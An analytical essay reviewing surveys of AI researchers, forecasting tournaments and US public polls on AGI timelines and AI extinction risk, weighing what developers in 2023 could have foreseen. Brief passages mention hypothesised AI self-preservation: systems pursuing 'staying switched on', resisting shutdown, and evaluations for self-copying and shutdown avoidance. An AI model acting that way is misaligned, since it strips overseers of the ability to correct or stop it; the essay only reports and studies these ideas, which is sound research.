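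Grace and colleagues calculated these dates from fitted curves instead of taking the middle answer. Each respondent linked three probabilities to three years, for example a 10% chance within ten years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Every curve eventually rises to 100%, so the method assumes that all respondents are certain HLMI will arrive sometime. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve, acknowledge that this is not strictly true.

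Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing. Only 4% did so for a 50% chance, though 16.5% did for a 90% chance. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of 123 participants had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That standard was harder and the participants were different, but the contrast suggests that, well before 2023, few AI researchers flatly denied that AGI could be built.

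The 2116 date for "full automation of labor" is the hardest result to explain. AI Impacts asked some respondents about this point, at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks.

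Both survey questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so economic deployment should not account for a long delay, although some respondents may have ignored the instruction. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe full automation as a matter of deployment as well as capability.

The preceding questions may be another reason. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Having at least one hard-to-automate job in mind may have pushed their answers decades into the future. Respondents were also told to assume, for the HLMI question but not for the question about occupations, that science would continue without major disruption.

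Even the HLMI date depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

A developer in 2023 could therefore have quoted either 2047 or 2116 as the researchers' forecast. The answers to the two questions differed less on the chance of an early arrival. Even when asked about full automation, researchers as a group gave at least a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2037.

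Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that passed the human benchmark. The respondents also expected machines to master the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues published in 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about four of the survey's milestones by the start of 2022, and it reached two. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that researchers in general were too cautious.

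Progress in mathematics since then has been faster than forecasters expected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that AI systems have performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, and have contributed new results in theoretical physics. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents still placed proving publishable theorems among the few tasks more than ten years away.

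Nobody had built HLMI by October 2026. This says little about the 2023 forecast, which gave only a 10% chance by 2027.

### Whether scaling would be enough

Researchers who gave the same date for HLMI, such as 2047, may have expected it to come from different methods, including larger language models or an idea that nobody has had yet. When Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices, 40% chose artificial neural networks and 33% chose methods that were "currently completely unknown".

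By 2022, neural networks dominated the field, and researchers disagreed about whether making them bigger would be enough. Michael and colleagues asked whether "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" could practically solve any important problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. Only 17% agreed. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would, the largest error in the survey, so they evidently thought confidence in scaling was much more common than it was.

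About half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure (50%) or strong built-in assumptions designed by experts (51%), neither of which large language models rely on. Most (62%) also expected the boom to end, with funding and jobs falling by at least half within thirty years.

However, 57% agreed that recent work on large models amounted to "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should. The 17% and 57% figures are compatible, because a researcher can consider this work a significant step toward AGI without thinking it is enough to get there. The statement that 17% agreed with also covered *any* important problem, so a researcher could reject it because of a single exception.

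Many researchers still doubted after GPT-4's release that current methods would lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its March 2025 report. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up existing systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered current AI approaches in general, though the headline mentions only language models. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes the sample as 475 people, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies.

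Field found a similar attitude in his 2025 survey, which asked respondents to rate the statement that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 2.40 and people in industry 2.29, while AI safety researchers averaged 3.57. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!"

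Both before and after 2023, a large majority of researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough to reach AGI. This is about the closest the surveys come to a consensus on any technical question, and a company that had only enlarged its models could cite it in its defence.

That defence has two weak points. First, an outcome judged "unlikely" can still happen. If engineers at the company thought scaling had a 20% chance of producing AGI, and that AGI would bring a 5% chance of disaster, they would truthfully have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey, yet their estimates would imply a 1% chance that their approach ended in disaster. Second, besides scaling, companies can look for whatever is missing, and the surveys did not ask whether current methods with several years of improvements could reach AGI. Both 2025 surveys also predate the strongest systems of 2026, so opinion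 may have changed since.

### Familiarity with safety research

If experts disagree this much, some of them may simply know more about the danger than others. Field tested this by asking respondents how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

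People were more worried if they knew terms such as "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

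People who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23). Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have a reason to read about AI safety and will pick up its vocabulary. The sample shows how this might happen, because it included up to about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited from a fellowship programme in Cambridge where Field did the study. They averaged 1.29 out of 5 on the statement about turning AI off, so almost none of them can have agreed with it.

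About 25 respondents knew "scalable oversight" well, and 15% of them is about four people. If all the safety researchers were among the 25, those four would be about a quarter of the remaining fifteen or so. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar respondents would then shrink from 26 percentage points to about 15, and would depend on a handful of answers.

Field also ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and then asked for their opinions again. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. The test was weak, with about twenty people per passage by the end and only a few minutes of reading,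 so it can't rule out that a longer education would change minds.

The Harvard audience of March 2026 provides some evidence for and against the idea that knowledge brings worry. Before the event, people who had read a great deal about the risk gave estimates no different from those of people who had read little, which counts against it. But after the talk, fifteen people with only a little earlier exposure raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. The average estimate among ten self-described experts fell by 4 points, though only two of them changed their answers. It is unclear whether the newcomers learned something or yielded to a confident speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

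Other surveys don't settle whether learning more about AI risk makes researchers more worried. In 2023, AI Impacts found that people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher risk estimates. Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between researchers' familiarity with AI safety and when they expected HLMI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. Ignorance cannot explain that disagreement. On this evidence, a court could not assume that a sceptical engineer in 2023 would have become worried by reading the literature.

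### How the choice of sample changes the answer

Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups the same question, and the mean probability given for an existential catastrophe ranged from 6% to 24%. Because the wording was identical, most of this fourfold difference must come from who received the question and who replied.

Surveys from the 2020s differ even more. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause an extinction-level outcome. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A month later, the Harvard audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% before the event and between 60% and 80% after it.

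The three questions differed. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and engineered disease, so the figure for AI alone can be no higher. Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. Even so, the order of the results is unsurprising given how each sample was formed. The summit brought together people who worked on existential risk, and the 59 were those who agreed to share their answers publicly. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

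Expected dates also vary with the sample. The median summit attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defining AGI as systems able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, AGI conference attendees said 2040 and the most-cited authors said 2050.

The AI authors are the best of these samples for judging opinion in 2023, because nobody selected them for their views on risk. The safety specialists' estimates still have some value, since people who study a hazard full-time may be worried because of what they have learned, though they may also have chosen the work because they were already worried. But their agreement with one another is poor evidence of agreement in the wider field, and a developer who asked only them in 2023 would have been misled about what most AI researchers believed.

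## Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Unlike the surveys, which did not require researchers to defend their estimates, the tournament had specialists and skilled general forecasters argue for months about the chance of disasters that could kill much or all of humanity. It ended that October, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Institute published the results in July 2023.

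### How the tournament worked

The Institute recruited 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general, and most worked in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers later merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and the merged teams debated the questions again before everyone gave new individual forecasts. Teams also wrote up the main arguments on each side, and the Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

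Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. For example, someone might put a risk at 5% while predicting a median of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. Only the two predictions affected that person's score. The hope is that predicting the views of careful people takes much the same thinking as predicting the event.

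There is some evidence that asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can produce accurate forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different methods. Those who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes themselves, and both groups did better than a control group. But the researchers could check the answers to the questions in that experiment, and they can't do that for a question about 2100.

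The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that possibly nothing in recorded history would qualify, since even the Black Death was spread over decades. The tournament defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, neither definition included "disempowerment", so the forecasts cover only deaths.

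### What the forecasters answered

A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute gives these median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

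The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was nearly six times as high. Both groups answered the same questions, so different wording can't explain the gap.

The experts' 3% median is close to the 5% median from AI Impacts' much larger survey of AI authors, but it is based on only 29 people. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' median, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters'. They also report medians of 2% for the nuclear and biological specialists and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk generally.

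Estimates varied far more within each group than the medians differed between groups. Among superforecasters' nonzero estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. All but two of the AI experts gave probabilities between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty.

Still, the superforecasters' figures are hard to call negligible. A 2.13% chance of at least 800 million deaths implies an expected toll of at least 17 million. The group's median estimate for a nuclear catastrophe on that scale by 2100 was 4%, about twice its median for AI. Half of the superforecasters put the AI risk below 2.13%, some of them far below.

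The two groups agreed more about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was that, in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI when asked to allocate $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought AI risk was underfunded in 2022 without considering it the greatest danger.

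In that closing survey, participants also estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. This estimate is more relevant to a company trying to build AGI. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The same superforecasters had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption, and Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadrupled their estimate. However, the closing question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify a cause of extinction. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so the broader question could account for much of the apparent rise.

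### Months of argument

Participants who doubted the risk thought that AI might need new breakthroughs, that people would defend themselves, and that a machine would have little reason to go to the effort of hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might resist being shut down, and might need to succeed only once. The objection about remote populations is much stronger against extinction than against the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which may be why both groups gave catastrophe a much higher probability than extinction.

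Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One suspected reason was that participants had too many questions to consider to think properly about AI.

The Institute tested this in April and May 2023, and the results came out in March 2024. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the subject for 80 hours and the median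 concerned participant for 31.

Sceptics and people concerned about AI risk forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little to that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4.

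The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments was not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely to come. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Almost nothing the participants thought they could learn by 2030 would resolve most of the disagreement.

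The two groups disagreed partly about speed. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

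The groups also reasoned from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Disagreement between experts from the two groups in 2023 therefore did not by itself show that either had overlooked the evidence.

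Sceptics did not necessarily think the danger could be ignored. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". This study can't show how common either outlook was, because the organisers chose participants because they disagreed.

### Percentages and rare events

The tournament's organisers also ran the experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of almost a million after reminders of the odds of unlikely events. A fall of that size would turn 2% into less than one in ten million. The version with the reminders also asked for odds instead of percentages, so the reminders may not explain the whole fall.

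The reminders may correct people who write 2% only because it sounds small. But they may also lead people to think the organisers expect a tiny answer, so the lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

A lawyer using any survey percentage as evidence would have to address this result, especially when claiming that a majority gave a probability above some threshold. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If reminders had moved one in seven of that 58% below the 5% threshold, the rest would not have been a majority. Questions that don't ask for a number, such as whether society should do more safety research, don't have this problem.

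Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents might show a similar effect, but they think that knowledge of AI and quantitative training may have made it smaller. The tournament gives this some support. Its AI experts gave a median of 0.02% for extinction by 2030, which shows that they could use very small numbers, yet they gave 3% for 2100 after months of thought. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is tens of thousands of times higher than one in ten million. Evidently, experts who think carefully about small probabilities don't all give answers as tiny as those of the college graduates who saw the reminders.

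### Short-term skill and the year 2100

The superforecasters' record of accuracy comes mainly from geopolitical and economic questions that resolve within a short time, so it may not justify a court in preferring their 0.38% to the experts' 3%. Before the tournament began, its designers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022).

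Very small probabilities make this worse, because if humanity survives to 2030, the forecasters who gave extinction a 0.02% chance and those who gave it 0.0001% will both look right.

Forecasters with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The 16 best-scoring superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the five best-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.24%. But superforecasters mostly did better because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another's views as much as insight.

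By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions against events. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

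AI progress surprised both groups, and superforecasters more. The Institute compared the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
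| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models helped with all four results, so together they are closer to one large surprise than to four. That surprise weakens a common reason for dismissing the danger, that capable AI is a long way off. It provides less evidence about the other half of the argument, whether such AI would kill people, because a forecaster can badly underestimate a system's mathematical ability and still be right that it will do no harm.

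The Institute also looked for a link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks, but the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term results so far give no good reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100. In 2023 nobody yet knew how the superforecasters' AI forecasts would turn out, so a developer could reasonably have cited their reputation in support of the lower figure.

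### The Institute's expert panel

In June 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Its forecasts show how a broader range of experts judged the danger after AI had advanced.

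Some of the panel's questions ask experts to predict what other panellists will conclude. The 2025 surveys dealt mainly with progress, and in one, the average expert predicted that, by 2030, "23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors" a scenario of rapid progress. This is a forecast of how panellists will vote, and it doesn't show how confident the experts were in that forecast. The Institute first reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but changed the wording after readers objected.

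In April and May 2026, LEAP panellists estimated the probability that "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert said 80% and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 80% figure is not quite the experts' probability that AGI will exist, since the panel could be slow to agree or could misjudge a system.

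In May and June 2026, the panel answered more direct questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Of all these forecasts, this one is closest to the number of deaths that would matter in an ordinary court case. However, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count, and the event need not involve AGI. The causes forecasters named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

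The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in 2022. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI remains no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The tournament's AI experts gave a slightly higher estimate of 12% in 2022, without assuming rapid progress. The two groups differ too much for this to show that experts had become less worried, but it suggests that the 30 experts of 2022 may have been more worried than a broader panel would have been.

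## Public opinion polls

American pollsters were asking about AI and human extinction years before ChatGPT. In spring 2015, the Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, a total of 44%. People who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as those who had heard nothing. Worry varied more by education. Among people with no more than a high school education, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates.

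Monmouth repeated the question in late January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. It found that 55% of 805 adults were worried, and that the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). The margin of error was 5.7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise. ChatGPT may not explain it either, because Monmouth published no figures for the years between the two polls, and people who had followed AI news closely in 2023 were no more worried than the rest.

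Before ChatGPT was released, researchers at Google and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*). Respondents widely expected AI to have a significant effect on society and strongly supported developing it responsibly. Worry was one of four common reactions, and the mix of reactions varied by country. The survey covered general attitudes rather than extinction, so it can't show whether people elsewhere shared the fears found in the 2023 polls described below, which sampled only Americans.

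### The polls of 2023

In early April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press objected that respondents had just answered two questions that could have frightened them. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

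YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April to address the criticism. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the alarming one later, and listed AI alongside eight other threats. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Ten per cent chose "impossible", but 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This was the same 46% total as in the first poll, so the order of the questions had evidently not produced that result.

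Naming a cause seemed to affect the answers. Before the second poll mentioned any particular threat, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the human race ending. Slightly more were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons doing so, although anyone concerned about one cause should also be concerned about humanity ending in general. YouGov attributes the result to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a detailed scenario more believable than a general one that includes it.

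AI ranked fifth of the nine threats listed, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). It ranked well above an alien invasion, but a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an invasion would end humanity, which suggests how readily people say they are concerned.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 adults between 9 and 15 May. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports that 61% believed AI is a threat to humanity's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) describes the 61% as believing that AI *could* threaten civilisation. That is a much weaker claim, since people can accept it while thinking the danger is remote. A threat to civilisation also need not kill everyone.

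Quinnipiac University asked that month whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54% said threaten and 31% said help. Someone who expected AI both to cure diseases and to endanger lives had no obvious answer.

Two organisations asked the public about the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, polled 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June and estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% agreed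 in that poll.

Rethink Priorities' lower figure is safer to quote because the Institute had a stake in the result, although the two polls also sampled different groups. A majority agreed in both polls. Younger people seem to have been less convinced. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, and Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, though it still estimated majority support in that group.

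The AI Policy Institute also reported that 86% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. This is one of the largest majorities in the 2023 polls, but the statement was easy to agree with because "could" covers any possibility, however small, and respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a catastrophe.

### Concerned about it but not expecting it

Polls from April 2023 appear to conflict. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. A week later, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults, and *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that only 4% of the public considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction. Rethink Priorities later reported that an estimated 66% had called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

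Rethink Priorities gave no time limit when it quoted the 66% who said AI was "not at all" likely to cause extinction. The April poll asked about extinction within ten years and within fifty, so the figure must refer to one of those periods and does not show that most people ruled out extinction for ever. The period was probably ten years. Elsey and Moss estimate that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, which would leave about 25% for "slightly likely". For fifty years the estimate was 22%, which would leave only about 12%.

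Someone who fears for their grandchildren can be concerned about AI and still think extinction within ten years is "not at all likely". If the two polls describe the same public, at least 12% of Americans held both views, because 46% and 66% add up to 112%.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that respondents could have been reporting how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, how anxious they felt, or a mixture. People can be concerned enough about a house fire to buy insurance without expecting one. In YouGov's own figures, more people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about an asteroid doing so, even though more people thought an asteroid was likely to do it.

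Elsey and Moss asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, including effects much milder than extinction. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Unlike YouGov, Elsey and Moss did not ask people to imagine the end of humanity before saying how they felt.

The 4% for AI comes from a question that let respondents choose only one threat. Nuclear war was the choice of 42%, and in the online discussion of the report on Rethink Priorities' April poll, a reader listed climate change at 27%, asteroids at 9% and a pandemic at 8%. Another contributor pointed out that AI could be many people's second choice without this showing in the results.

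Arranged from the least demanding claim to the most demanding, the answers are easier to reconcile:

| What respondents said in 2023 | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation | Reuters/Ipsos, May | 61% |
| Worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | Monmouth University Poll, January | 55% |
| Concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April | 46% |
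| AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race, with no time limit | YouGov, April | 44% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | Elsey and Moss, April | 22% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Elsey and Moss, April | 9% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Elsey and Moss, April | 4% |

The largest drop between neighbouring rows comes when the question sets a time limit. Some of that drop may be due to the labels, since "somewhat likely" sounds weaker than "moderately likely".

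In June, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% would have answered zero, so about 87% would have given extinction at least some chance.

The public's median of 15% was three times the 5% that AI researchers gave later that year, even though the researchers' question also covered outcomes that people could survive. However, the public's figure is less precise than this comparison suggests. Such estimates can fall steeply when the question changes, as the experiment with college graduates showed, and Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not understand what their percentages imply.

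The 4% figure is nearly irrelevant to a court deciding what an ordinary person would have foreseen. A driver may think that drunk drivers are the most likely cause of a fatal crash and still foresee that worn brakes could kill someone. Questions about general concern are a little more useful, but the answers mix how likely people think a harm is with how bad it would be. The questions about possibility and likelihood are closest to the legal test.

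In answer to those questions, a majority of Americans said in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity. Fewer than half thought extinction was likely, even with no time limit, and fewer than a quarter thought it at least moderately likely within fifty years. A plaintiff could fairly claim that the public was familiar with the danger, though a defendant could fairly reply that most people did not expect extinction in their lifetimes.

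Elsey and Moss estimated that 67% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. Most Americans therefore seem to have accepted something close to the claim that AGI can be built, while doubting that it would destroy humanity soon.

None of the extinction questions covered whether an AI system might kill one person, or a hundred. Monmouth's January 2023 poll came closer by asking about jobs in which a machine's mistake could be fatal. Sixty-four per cent thought it was a bad idea for robotic nurses to diagnose bedridden patients and give them medicine, and 58% opposed letting AI make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. Monmouth didn't ask people why they objected. Fear of deadly mistakes is an obvious reason, but some may simply have preferred a human nurse.

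### Whether people had real opinions

Few Americans had thought much about AI and extinction before pollsters raised the subject. People asked about an unfamiliar topic often make up an answer on the spot instead of admitting that they have no opinion. Elsey and Moss call such answers "pseudo-opinions" and acknowledge that their poll may include some.

In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 30% of respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". The interviewer read them a short definition, and a few minutes later only 1% of the whole sample said they didn't know how worried they were about AI threatening the human race. At least 29% of the sample must therefore have given an opinion on the danger of AI just after learning the term. By January 2023, the share who had never heard the term had fallen to 9%, but 13% had heard nothing about recent developments, and almost nobody answered "don't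 know".

Polls on whether AI will do more good or more harm give another reason for doubt. Only 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected more good than harm in January 2023, but Elsey and Moss found 48% in April. Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may have suggested something hostile. Elsey and Moss also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, and 19% of their respondents chose an even balance, compared with 46% of Monmouth's. The shares expecting more harm were much closer, at 41% in Monmouth's poll and 31% in Elsey and Moss's. Many people apparently had no firm view and chose whichever answer the options made easy.

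Repeated polls on extinction gave steadier results. YouGov's two April polls gave the same 46% despite their different designs, and YouGov mentions that another company, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question. An academic survey asked the question again later in 2023, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 51.5% were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities found almost no change in Americans' daily worry between mid-April and early June, although the Center for AI Safety's statement had come out in between. A random June respondent would have been more worried than a random April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

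Answers about policy also changed little with the wording of the question. YouGov randomly divided its second sample into thirds and asked each a different version of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Elsey and Moss, using what they considered a more neutral wording, estimated 51% support and 25% opposition.

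However, a steady total doesn't prove that individuals have settled opinions. If every American answered by tossing a coin, every poll would find about 50% concerned. To rule this out, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same question months later, but these comparisons used separate samples.

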